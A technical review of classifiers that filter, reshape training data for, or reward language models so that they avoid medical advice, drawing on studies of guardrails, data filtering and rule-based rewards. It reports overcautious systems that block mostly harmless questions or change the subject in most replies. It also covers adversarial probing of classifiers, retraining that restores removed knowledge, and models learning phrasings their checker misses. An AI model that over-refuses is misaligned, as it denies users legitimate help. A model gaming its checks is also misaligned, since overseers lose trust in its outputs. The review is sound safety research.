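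Redwood never built this system. It would use the same classifier to provide the reward and then to check the trained model's outputs, so one risk is that the failure rate measured before training would no longer apply.

The team later added a note to the report saying that these questions were subtler than it had thought and that it no longer fully stood by its claims. In its September post, the team suggested that a similar project could make a trained generator the final product after all. A classifier can let an injury through because it doesn't understand the sentence, but a generator that describes an injury vividly presumably understands something about injuries, so the team hoped it could also learn to avoid them.

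### g-AMIE and clinicians under the same rule

Google's g-AMIE, which interviews patients and leaves the advice to a doctor, filters out individualised advice, which is harder to define. Its dialogue agent is instructed not to give such advice, but worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. Vedadi and colleagues considered instructions alone insufficient, so they added a guardrail agent to remove any individualised advice from the dialogue agent's replies.

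To test the system, the researchers wrote 60 scenarios and had actors play the patients in text consultations. The actors knew not to expect a diagnosis, but had scripted instructions to raise concerns and ask questions, including about what was wrong with them. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The physicians had at most about five years of independent practice. The researchers told all the clinicians to follow the same rule as g-AMIE.

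An independent physician then rated whether each consultation contained individualised advice:

| | No individualised advice | Definitely individualised advice |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 5% |
| Primary care physicians | 71.7% | 15% |

The consultations missing from both columns were unclear to some degree. One included a message from g-AMIE that a more detailed log of the patient's blood pressure would be helpful. In another, a nurse practitioner explained a pathology report that the patient had already received. In one of the clear violations, a physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood work was on the way and that it was important to adjust the dose.

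When one actor asked g-AMIE whether the symptoms could mean cancer, it acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss possible diagnoses. The rule didn't seem to make the interviews worse. g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians did, and the actors preferred talking to it.

The gap between g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants is one consultation out of 60, far too small to rank them. Only one person rated each consultation, and raters often disagree about what counts as individualised advice. The physicians' result is clearly worse, but Vedadi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. Physicians are used to giving advice when they see fit, many learned to link diagnosis to history-taking, and nobody had trained them for this unusual task.

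The study also can't show how much the filter contributed, because it didn't test g-AMIE without its guardrail agent. The 90% was measured with both the instructions and the filter in place.

The 10% rate is per consultation, so it isn't directly comparable with Redwood's 0.003%. The system can fail at any turn of a consultation, and the 100 earlier conversations that medical students labelled for Google had about 13 turns each. If the consultations in the study were equally long, and each of the six doubtful ones contained one piece of advice, less than 1% of turns contained advice.

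### General guardrails on dangerous medical questions

Developers who don't want to build a medical filter can put a general-purpose safety classifier in front of the main model. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (June 2026), Li, Sun and colleagues tested four such guardrails on MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 questions about subjects such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and lethal drug interactions. Many of the questions sound like ordinary clinical or forensic queries. The guardrails classify responses by whether they give dangerous help, so a response can contain medical advice and still be safe.

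Three small open guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma, each blocked about 97% to 99% of the dangerous questions, by the paper's percentages. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%. The researchers also tested the filters on 1,000 harmless questions from an American medical licensing exam. According to the main text, Llama Guard 3 wrongly blocked 7.4% of them, ShieldGemma 5.3%, Granite Guardian 3.8% and OpenAI's service 0.2%.

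These figures are approximate. The appendix gives 6.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 1.3% for ShieldGemma, and the main text's count of dangerous questions that ShieldGemma blocked comes to 95%, not the stated 98.5%. Exam questions also differ from the messages patients write.

The researchers then placed three of the guardrails in front of several small language models. A model never saw a question that the guardrail had blocked. The table gives the share of dangerous questions that led to an unsafe response, for two of the guardrails:

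| Main model | No guardrail | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 34.0% |

OpenAI's service blocked nearly half of the questions, and it removed nearly half of the unsafe responses from OpenBioLLM, a medical model that answers most of what it is asked. But it removed only about a tenth of Qwen's unsafe responses and none of Llama's, probably because it blocked the more obvious questions, which Llama was already refusing. Multiplying Llama's failure rate by the filter's would have given a predicted rate of about 0.9% for the two together.

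Llama Guard 3 prevented nearly all the unsafe responses but made the output much less helpful. Li and colleagues scored each response on whether it avoided dangerous detail and still offered useful guidance, such as a general safety principle and a suggestion to see a doctor. On the dangerous questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 96.2 out of 100 without a guardrail and 1.3 with Llama Guard 3.

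Most of this drop is due to the scoring, which gives zero to a block with no other reply because it offers no guidance. Llama Guard 3 let through only 1.4% of the questions, and 1.4% of 96.2 is about 1.3. The score might have been much higher if the system had replied to blocked questions with a poison line's number and advice on getting help.

Llama had answered about 18 of the 1,100 questions unsafely. The guardrail prevented nearly all of those responses, but it blocked 1,085 questions, most of which Llama would have handled with a careful refusal and some useful guidance. The same guardrail is much easier to justify for OpenBioLLM, where it prevented about 680 unsafe responses.

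Li and colleagues tested the guardrails only on the input. An output filter could have let the careful refusals through, because it would have judged what the model wrote. Using a better main model is another solution. GPT-5.3, with no added guardrail, gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of the questions and scored 99.7 for safe helpfulness.

### A filter for harmful advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used an output filter that allowed personal advice unless it was harmful. In Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The filter was meant to protect the participants, but it also gave the researchers an estimate of how often GPT-4o's advice was harmful.

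The researchers recruited clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors to write grading criteria and rate example responses from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on these ratings, and it predicted the exact level 70% of the time. A second version, which only had to separate safe responses from harmful ones, was 96% accurate. With just a prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 93%.

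The 96% probably overstates how well the filter handled borderline responses. The paper describes the test as separating levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4, which leaves out level 2. During the study, the filter was supposed to catch everything above level 1.

The classifier checked every message before the participant saw it. If it flagged a message, the system discarded it and GPT-4o wrote another. Afterwards the researchers read the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received at least one such message.

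The researchers gave half of the advice groups a prompt that stressed safety, and found no sign that it reduced harmful advice. They conclude that prompting has limited impact, but only 22 people were affected across the whole study, so a moderate benefit would have been hard to detect.

A bad message that got past the filter could well have mattered, because about three quarters of the people who had discussed a personal problem said two to three weeks later that they had followed the advice. Even for high-stakes advice, more than 60% said they had.

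The researchers read only the flagged messages, so the 0.09% leaves out any harmful advice that the classifier missed. If it caught 90% of harmful messages, participants saw about one for every nine that it stopped, and if it caught half, they saw as many as it stopped. No participant reported harmful or distressing content, which is mildly reassuring, but people don't always recognise bad advice.

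### Measuring rare failures

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. g-AMIE gave no definite advice in 60 consultations, so the true rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 consultations with no failures.

The UK researchers could have estimated how many harmful messages the classifier missed by reading a random sample of the messages it accepted. But if they had read 3,000 and found none harmful, they would only have shown that the rate of harmful messages among those accepted was below about 0.1%, which is no lower than the rate of harmful messages they had already found. They could have learned more from the same amount of reading by focusing on messages that the classifier only just accepted.

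Redwood Research's test was far larger, but its estimate still rests on two misses. Redwood estimated that at a failure rate of 0.003%, finding one more failure by random sampling would take about 30,000 labels and cost around $10,000. Showing reliably that adversarial training had reduced the rate from 0.003% to 0.0022% would have taken roughly six million labels for each classifier, or about $2 million at the same price.

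A few unusual prompts could also change the estimate greatly. If the classifier accepts only one completion in a hundred for a prompt, the system keeps sampling until one is accepted, so a miss there counts about a hundred times as much as a miss on an easy prompt. One more such miss in Redwood's test set would have raised the estimated failure rate from 0.003% to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues say they probably overlooked a few such cases, which makes their error bars too narrow.

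Deliberate attacks find failures much faster, at about $8 per failure with Redwood's tools. They show that failures exist and how much effort it takes to find one, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure but hardly changed the failure rate on ordinary stories, so neither measurement can replace the other. For a medical chatbot whose users mostly ask plain questions, the failure rate on ordinary questions is more useful.

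Measuring very low failure rates also requires very good labels. Of the four different injuries that at least one of Redwood's classifiers missed in the test set, the researchers considered only one clearly an injury. When failures are this rare, the measured rate depends on how people read a handful of ambiguous sentences. With medical advice, this problem would appear at much higher failure rates. When three medical students disagree about one turn in five, a developer can't meaningfully claim that advice gets through 0.003% of the time without first settling what counts as advice.

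## Selecting and rewriting training data with a classifier

An output filter leaves the main model unchanged, so the model keeps writing medical advice for the filter to catch. A developer can instead run the classifier over the training data to change what the model learns to write. In 2020, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this against an ordinary output filter. They started with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that had been trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then on politer conversations written by paid workers.

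### A classifier trained on forum names

The researchers trained their classifier for sensitive topics, including medical advice, on Reddit threads labelled by forum, so it needed almost no hand labelling. They used existing lists of forums on each topic and counted threads from all other forums as safe. The labels were noisy, since people wander off topic and discuss religion outside religious forums. To check the classifier, they had pairs of workers each discuss one of the topics. This produced 1,811 examples from 131 conversations, of which only 19 were about medical advice.

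| Topic | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 400 | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Religion | 496 | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Drugs | 295 | 89.0% | 79.7% |
| Medical advice | 284 | 82.4% | 70.8% |
| Sex and relationships | 336 | 77.7% | 32.1% |

The classifier recognised 201 of the 284 medical examples. Some of the 83 misses may have been harmless, because a chat about painkillers that it labelled "drugs" would still have triggered the filter. The precision figures are less informative because every example belongs to one of the five topics, so they measure only how often the classifier mislabels one topic as another, not how often it flags ordinary conversation. In friendly chats with people, the chatbot changed the subject in 8.0% of its replies with the topic filter, compared with 2.6% with a filter for toxic language.

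### Four uses of one classifier

The classifier's first use is as an output filter, which the paper calls a two-stage model. When the classifier raises a flag, the chatbot gives a canned apology or suggests talking about one of 1,087 safe topics, such as the singer Gary Numan.

The other three designs change the training data. For these, Xu and colleagues used only the toxicity classifier, never the topic classifier.

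- **Removal** deletes an example if the classifier flags the message or the reply, which left 70% of the data. A harsher version deletes everything by any author with more than 12% of posts flagged, which left 30%.
- **Control tokens** keep all the data but add a marker to each example for whether the classifier judged the reply safe or unsafe. At deployment, the developer always supplies the "safe" marker.
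- **Baked-in safety** keeps the flagged message but replaces the reply with a canned one. The main model learns when to change the subject, and needs no classifier afterwards.

The researchers tested safety using 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and three raters judged each new reply. They tested engagingness by having other raters compare conversations with two chatbots and choose the one they would rather talk to at length.

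| Design | Replies judged safe | Preferred to the original chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% | – |
| Topic filter | 73.3% | 37% |
| Toxicity filter | 87.2% | 45% |
| Toxicity and topic filters | 92.2% | 50% |
| Toxicity filter trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, with the topic filter | 96.6% | 51% |
| Baked-in, added by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% |
| Baked-in, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 45% |

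Of the engagingness scores in the table, only the topic filter's 37% differs significantly from an even split. Changing the subject so often may have annoyed people, but the chatbot with both filters changed it just as often and scored 50%. Xu and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. A baked-in version that gave the canned apology instead of proposing a new topic also scored significantly worse than the original, at 40%.

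The raters judged whether replies were offensive, and nobody counted how often the chatbot gave medical advice. The experiment therefore shows how a medical-topic filter affects a conversation, but not how much medical advice it prevents.

Baked-in safety did worse than a filter using the same toxicity classifier, with 75.6% of replies judged safe compared with 87.2%. It also relied heavily on changing the subject. An automatic toxicity check flagged 0.9% of the fine-tuned version's replies to Reddit conversations, down from 10.0% for the original model. But the fine-tuned version proposed a new topic in 66% of its replies, and the version trained from scratch did so in 97%. Both almost never did this in politer conversations. A health chatbot that changed the subject this often would rarely give bad advice, but it wouldn't be much use.

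The main test of removal and of control tokens used smaller models, with 400 million parameters. The table shows how often the automatic check flagged these models' replies to Reddit conversations, before and after fine-tuning on the politer conversations.

| Design | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 15.9% | – |
| Removing authors | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Removing examples | 5.8% | 6.8% |
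| "Safe" control token | 6.1% | – |
| Baked-in | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| Baked-in, with many canned replies in the fine-tuning data too | – | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary conversation erased most of the safe behaviour trained into the model, even though the conversations were polite. Mixing canned replies into the fine-tuning data restored it. A model taught to decline medical questions could lose that behaviour in the same way during later training on something unrelated.

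The control token clearly had an effect, since 74.4% of replies were flagged when it was set to "unsafe". But adding it to the larger model by fine-tuning only reduced flags from 10.0% to 8.0%. Human raters did not judge the "safe" token, but they did judge a "calm" style token that had done even better on the automatic check, and they found no improvement on provoked conversations.

Xu and colleagues recommended the filter trained on provoked conversations for immediate use, but in the long term they preferred a model that works without a separate filter. They argued that a separate filter uses extra compute, that someone could remove it, and that a chatbot should understand for itself when what it is saying is unsafe.

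### Rewriting instead of deleting

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied updated versions of these designs to the much larger body of text used in pretraining. They scored web text for harm with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little harmful text as possible. A language model then rewrote harmful passages to keep the facts and explain the danger. It turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why.

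Developers can also insert a marker at random points in harmful training text. A model trained on this text learns to predict the marker when its own output is turning harmful, so it in effect acts as its own classifier. At deployment, the system drafts several continuations in parallel and drops those most likely to lead to the marker.

Together these measures cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% and modestly increased refusals of harmless ones. The classifiers scored harm in general, so the result doesn't show how well rewriting would work for medical advice. Rewriting seems well suited to it, though, because a rewriter could turn "take two of these every six hours" into a statement of the dosage on the packet and who should check with a doctor first. A false positive would also do less damage than if the text were deleted, because rewriting would keep the facts.

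Deleting harmful text can even be counterproductive. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares four models with 1.7 billion parameters. Each trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, with the rewritten text and refusals added for the rest. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining. That model knew less about harm and had also seen no refusals, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

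### Removing medicine from pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted a model with as little medical knowledge as possible. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous subjects such as bioweapons, because small models have too little knowledge of those subjects to test. Biology was the proxy for related knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

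The classifier detects medical knowledge rather than medical advice. It counts "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" as medical, along with text about symptoms, treatments and human physiology, but it excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

Existing classifiers mostly judge whole documents, but Rathi and Radford wanted to judge each token. They got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. The procedure has four steps:

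1. Have one language model describe each feature in words and another pick out the medical ones. About 600 features remained after they discarded those with unreliable descriptions.
2. Label a token as medical if at least two of these features respond far more strongly than usual.
3. Extend the label to neighbouring tokens where at least one medical feature is active, and repeat until nothing changes. This is how all of "insert the catheter" gets the label, and not just "catheter".
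4. Train a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, because running the autoencoder over the whole training set would take too much compute.

The small classifier reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether it infects people or computers. On web text it reached an F1 of 0.894 against the autoencoder's labels, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, an existing general-purpose model.

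To filter a token, the researchers either left it in place but didn't train the model to predict it, or replaced it with a placeholder so that the model never saw it. The placeholder worked better.

Filtering tokens can work better than filtering documents because medical knowledge is scattered across documents. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Deleting the flagged documents therefore removes a lot of unrelated text and still leaves medical passages in the rest. Rathi and Radford trained models at many filtering thresholds and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. When token and document filtering gave the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers.

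The effect grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. The factor was about 30 for document filtering. The 7,000 figure may slightly overstate the effect of token filtering, because the researchers used the same autoencoder method to clean the test texts. Exam questions don't have this problem, and the effect was still large there, with the filtered models scoring about as well as guessing on two medical exams.

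Scores on biology questions fell slightly, and those on other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison with models of about a billion parameters, removing a fifth of the text by each method. They measured how much the loss on correct exam answers rose:

| Method | Medicine | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 |
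| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token filtering removed more medicine but also more biology, and both methods removed about three times as much medicine as biology. The researchers didn't compare the two methods at equal medical loss, so this isn't a direct test of Rathi and Radford's claim. The result does suggest that token filtering's advantage may be smaller for exam questions than for predicting the text of papers.

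Anyone who can download a model can try to teach it medicine again. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found document filtering more than ten times as resistant to such retraining as the best attempts to erase knowledge after training. But in Glarou and Jaggi's test, the document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The token-filtered model needed 230,000. Adding training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted text raised this to about 2.1 million. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that deletion alone guarantees little because it removes information about the deleted texts but doesn't determine how quickly the finished model can learn from new ones.

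A developer may also want some users to have the knowledge that filtering removes. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) confine what a model learns about each restricted subject to a small added module. The developer can switch the module off for most users and leave it on for others, such as a vetted laboratory. With a module off, the model performed much like one trained on filtered data. The researchers haven't yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used the method in its production models.

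### A user asks about a dose

A user might ask, "How much ibuprofen can I take with a stomach ulcer?" A model trained to give a particular reply has learned that ibuprofen is risky here, so it can decline to name a dose, explain that the drug can make an ulcer bleed, and tell the user to speak to a pharmacist. This knowledge makes the refusal useful, but it may also let a persistent user get a dose out of the model.

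A model trained without medical text can't reveal medical knowledge it never learned, but the filtering doesn't train it to decline medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi make this point about filtering in general. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still answered health questions, often fluently. Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, one recommended regular lung cleaning. Another blamed botulism on peer pressure and social media. Their paper gives two figures for how much less often the token-filtered models answered correctly, 10 times and up to 20 times.

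Removing medical knowledge from the training data made the model's health advice worse but didn't stop the model from giving it. "Clean your lungs regularly" is still health advice by IBM's definition. A filtered model can also repeat a dose from a leaflet that the user pastes in. Rathi and Radford cite *Deep Ignorance* for the finding that document filtering fails when the missing information is in the prompt, and they recommend using other safeguards alongside filtering.

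One such safeguard is to remove the knowledge and then train the model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

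This seems to conflict with Sam and colleagues' result that a model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusing medical questions is easier because the model only has to notice words it was never trained on, whereas toxic text uses familiar words in a hurtful way. In support of this, they found that small models trained with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects but were much worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease.

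If this explanation is right, the method suits a ban on medicine as a subject much better than a ban on medical advice. The general fact "ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" and the advice "with your ulcer, switch to paracetamol" draw on the same knowledge, so a model that can give the first can also give the second. A developer who wants health information without individual advice has to teach the main model the difference, by replacing or rewriting the training examples that give such advice.

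None of these experiments used a medical-advice classifier to select or rewrite training data. Xu and colleagues came closest, but used their medical topic labels only for an output filter.

### How label errors reach the main model

The same classifier error causes different problems in each design. A developer might want to train on the 10,000 replies in the earlier example, where IBM's detector flagged 170 of the 200 that gave advice and 1,401 of the harmless ones.

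If the developer deletes the flagged replies, 8,429 replies remain, 30 of which give advice. A main model that imitated this data perfectly would give advice 0.36% of the time, the same rate that rejection sampling achieves with this detector. The deletion also removes a seventh of the harmless data, which may be tolerable.

If the developer replaces the flagged replies with refusals, the 30 pieces of advice remain in the training data, and 89% of the refusals replace harmless replies. The questions those replies answered are probably mostly about health, so the main model could learn to refuse the whole subject. Replacement therefore needs a much higher threshold than deletion, or a second check on everything the classifier flags.

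With control tokens, the 30 missed replies are marked "safe" and the 1,401 harmless ones "unsafe". Asking for safe replies would then steer the model away from some of the health information the developer wanted to keep.

Rathi and Radford measured how classifier errors affect filtering by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold, so that the classifier removed more text, could make up for a poor classifier if the main model was large enough, though it also made the model somewhat worse at everything else. Roland and colleagues handled missing labels by letting all the modules learn from unlabelled text. When half the data had no labels, their method removed knowledge better than filtering did.

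Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, which Roland and colleagues list as an open question. If a medical-advice classifier regularly misses "people in your position usually find that two tablets help", that phrasing stays in the training data while plainer advice disappears. The main model then learns to give advice that way. The pressure towards such phrasing is weaker than when the classifier's score is the reward, because the model is only imitating existing text, but an output filter that uses the same classifier will also miss it.

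If the trained model is checked with a classifier similar to the one that labelled its training data, the check can miss the same unsafe replies. For their automatic check of the baked-in chatbots, Xu and colleagues used an earlier toxicity classifier, trained on some of the same data as the one that had labelled the examples. It flagged under 1% of the fine-tuned chatbot's replies to Reddit conversations. Human raters judged about a quarter of the chatbot's replies unsafe when people were trying to provoke it. Those conversations were much harder, which explains some of the gap, but only people reading the replies could have found whatever both classifiers missed.

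## Experiments with the classifier as a reward

Redwood Research never trained its story generator against its injury classifier, because the filter already kept out nearly all the injuries. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with a classifier as part of the reward. Sparrow answered factual questions with help from Google Search and had to follow 23 rules, including one against medical advice.

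### One classifier for 23 rules

The medical rule barred Sparrow from offering medical advice or giving an impression of medical expertise. Sparrow was supposed to suggest a doctor instead, though it could answer general questions about biology and medicine. A lawyer at DeepMind helped with the wording, but the rule doesn't include a definition of advice like IBM's and Google's, so raters had to decide for themselves whether "adults with a fever should drink plenty of fluids" broke it.

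To collect examples, the researchers showed each rater one rule and asked for a conversation that would lead the chatbot to break it. The rater then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. This produced 14,576 conversations, each rated against one or more rules.

The classifier was trained from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model that Sparrow was also built from. Its prompt contained a conversation and one rule, and it learned to answer yes or no to whether Sparrow had followed that rule, so a single classifier could check any of the 23 rules. Because the rule came at the end of the prompt, the classifier could process the conversation once and reuse most of that computation for every rule.

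### How the score entered the system

The researchers used the classifier in two ways. At deployment, Sparrow wrote eight responses, four from its own knowledge and four based on search results, and showed the user the one with the highest score. The score also depended on a preference model, which predicted which response raters would like best:

score = e^R / (e^R + e^M) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

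R is the response's preference score and M is the average preference score. The first factor is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer this response to an average one. Each rᵢ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the response follows rule i, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these estimates.

The geometric mean gives each rule very little weight. Suppose the classifier is 95% sure that a response breaks the medical rule and certain that it follows the other 22. The second factor is then 0.05^(1/23), or 0.88, so the response loses only 12% of its score for almost certainly giving medical advice. If raters would prefer it to an average response at least 57% of the time, it still scores higher than an average response that follows every rule. If the medical rule were the only one, the factor would be 0.05 and the response could not outscore the average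 one.

The other use was in reinforcement learning, where the reward for a response was

reward = R′ + (1/n) × (r₁′ + r₂′ + … + rₙ′) − penalties for length and bad formatting

The dashes mark scores that the researchers put on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A fall of one standard deviation in the medical rule score lowers the reward by 1/23, while the same fall in the preference score lowers it by 1. A KL penalty kept Sparrow close to its starting point. The training prompts included questions, some of them medical, that another language model had written to provoke bad answers.

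When raters tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on the preference score alone made the chatbot more popular but also more likely to break rules. Combining the rule reward with the provocative questions produced the lowest violation rate.

### Why medical advice did not improve

The 8% is an average over 18 rules. Sparrow resisted probing better than the untrained chatbot on most of them, but Glaese and colleagues list five where training didn't help: medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, microaggressions and insults. They suggest three explanations:

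- Sparrow often found convincing search results to support an answer on a medical or financial topic.
- The researchers collected less data for some rules, to protect raters from upsetting material.
- Many of the people who trained the preference model had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke them.

The paper's own data counts against the second explanation for medicine:

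| Rule against | Ratings | Judged violations | Among the five that didn't improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming opinions or emotions | 4,302 | 41% | No |
| Medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | Yes |
| Legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | Yes |
| Financial advice | 1,013 | 16% | No |
| Insults | 562 | 14% | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 546 | 14% | Yes |
| Threats | 517 | 9% | No |
| Microaggressions | 515 | 10% | Yes |
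| Sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | No |

A shortage of data may well explain the results for insults and stereotypes, but it doesn't explain the result for medical advice, which had the seventh-highest number of ratings of the 23 rules, including about 220 violations. The rule against threats had fewer than 50 rated violations and isn't on the list of failures.

The other two explanations are more plausible, especially given the reward formula. Few raters would choose a threatening response, so the preference score and the rule score usually agree about threats. But a rater may well prefer a specific suggestion with a source for a tingling leg over "ask a doctor". The preference score then favours advice, and one rule among 23 has too little weight to offset that. Financial advice doesn't fit this account well, since it should have the same problem. The paper gives the results by rule only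 as a chart, so it's hard to tell how much the two kinds of advice differed.

### Specific rules against a general one

DeepMind also tested whether separate rules were worth having. Raters held 1,078 conversations with the untrained chatbot. In half, they tried to make it break one specific rule, and in the other half, to make it say anything harmful. Two other raters then checked each conversation against every rule.

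Raters told to target a specific rule were better at finding violations of it than raters given a general instruction. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which raters seldom thought of on their own even though it was on their list of examples. However, raters given the general instruction found at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered.

Raters also agreed more on whether a conversation broke any specific rule (chance-corrected agreement of 0.53) than on whether it was harmful in general (0.37).

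The classifiers showed the same pattern. A classifier that read each rule separately reached an AUC of 0.85 at detecting whether a conversation broke any rule, compared with 0.77 for one trained only to separate safe from unsafe conversations. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-reading classifier still did better than the general one trained on all the data. Some of the gap may come from the training method, because the rule-reading classifier answered in words and the general one used a small added layer.

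### Separate rewards for separate errors

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) split the reward further, by type of error and by where in the response the error occurs.

Their simplest experiment used one narrow classifier, the widely used toxicity detector Perspective, to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in two ways. In the first, GPT-2 received a reward at the end of the response, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score. In the second, it received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it.

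These sentence rewards add up to the score at the start minus the score at the end, because the intermediate scores cancel. Apart from a constant, both methods therefore give a response the same total reward. The second method only adds information about which sentence caused the problem. It reduced the average worst toxicity score among four responses from 0.192 to 0.081, while the single reward reduced it to 0.130. The text also stayed more fluent. However, Perspective provided both the reward and the final measurement, so the experiment can't rule out that GPT-2 learned to write toxic text that Perspective misses.

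For the main experiment, the researchers trained a small model to answer questions from supplied passages. Three reward models each looked for one type of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, checked for each part of a sentence
- false or unverifiable claims, checked for each sentence
- missing information, checked for the whole response

The total reward was a weighted sum of the three rewards, minus a KL penalty. None of the reward models was very accurate. The relevance model was right 70% of the time and the factual model 78%, while the completeness model picked the more complete of two responses 71% of the time. A single model of overall preference, trained for comparison, picked the preferred response only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

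Raters preferred answers from the model trained on the three rewards in 30.5% of comparisons and answers from the model trained on overall preference in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The advantage is modest, but the second model had been trained on exactly this sort of preference. Factual errors fell clearly, while relevance hardly improved. The researchers examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all involved background information, which is closely related to the question but doesn't answer it. A reward that is unreliable on background information is of little use for training the main model when to include it.

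The researchers then removed one reward model at a time. In the table, relevance and accuracy are the shares of text that the reward models classified as free of error, and completeness is an average score with no fixed range.

| Reward models used | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
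| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Relevance and accuracy each got worse when no classifier measured them during training. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Without the accuracy reward, it answered briefly and made things up, and its accuracy fell below its level before training.

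A medical-advice classifier used as the only reward would have the same weakness, since answers that avoid health would score well. The developer would also need to reward useful health information, and the relative weight of the two rewards would matter. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average length fell from 110 to 75 and the accuracy score fell from 0.860 to 0.760.

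### OpenAI's yes-or-no statements

OpenAI found a way to choose the weights so that the total reward puts responses in the right order. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "criticises the user". They then used a language model to estimate the probability that each statement was true. The reward was

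total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here the φs are mostly these probabilities, and the ws are weights. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. They adjusted the weights until the total reward, including helpfulness, ranked the better responses clearly above the worse ones. Mu and colleagues point out that Sparrow had no such step. For Sparrow's medical rule, this step would have shown before training whether a popular piece of advice could still outscore a response that followed the rule.

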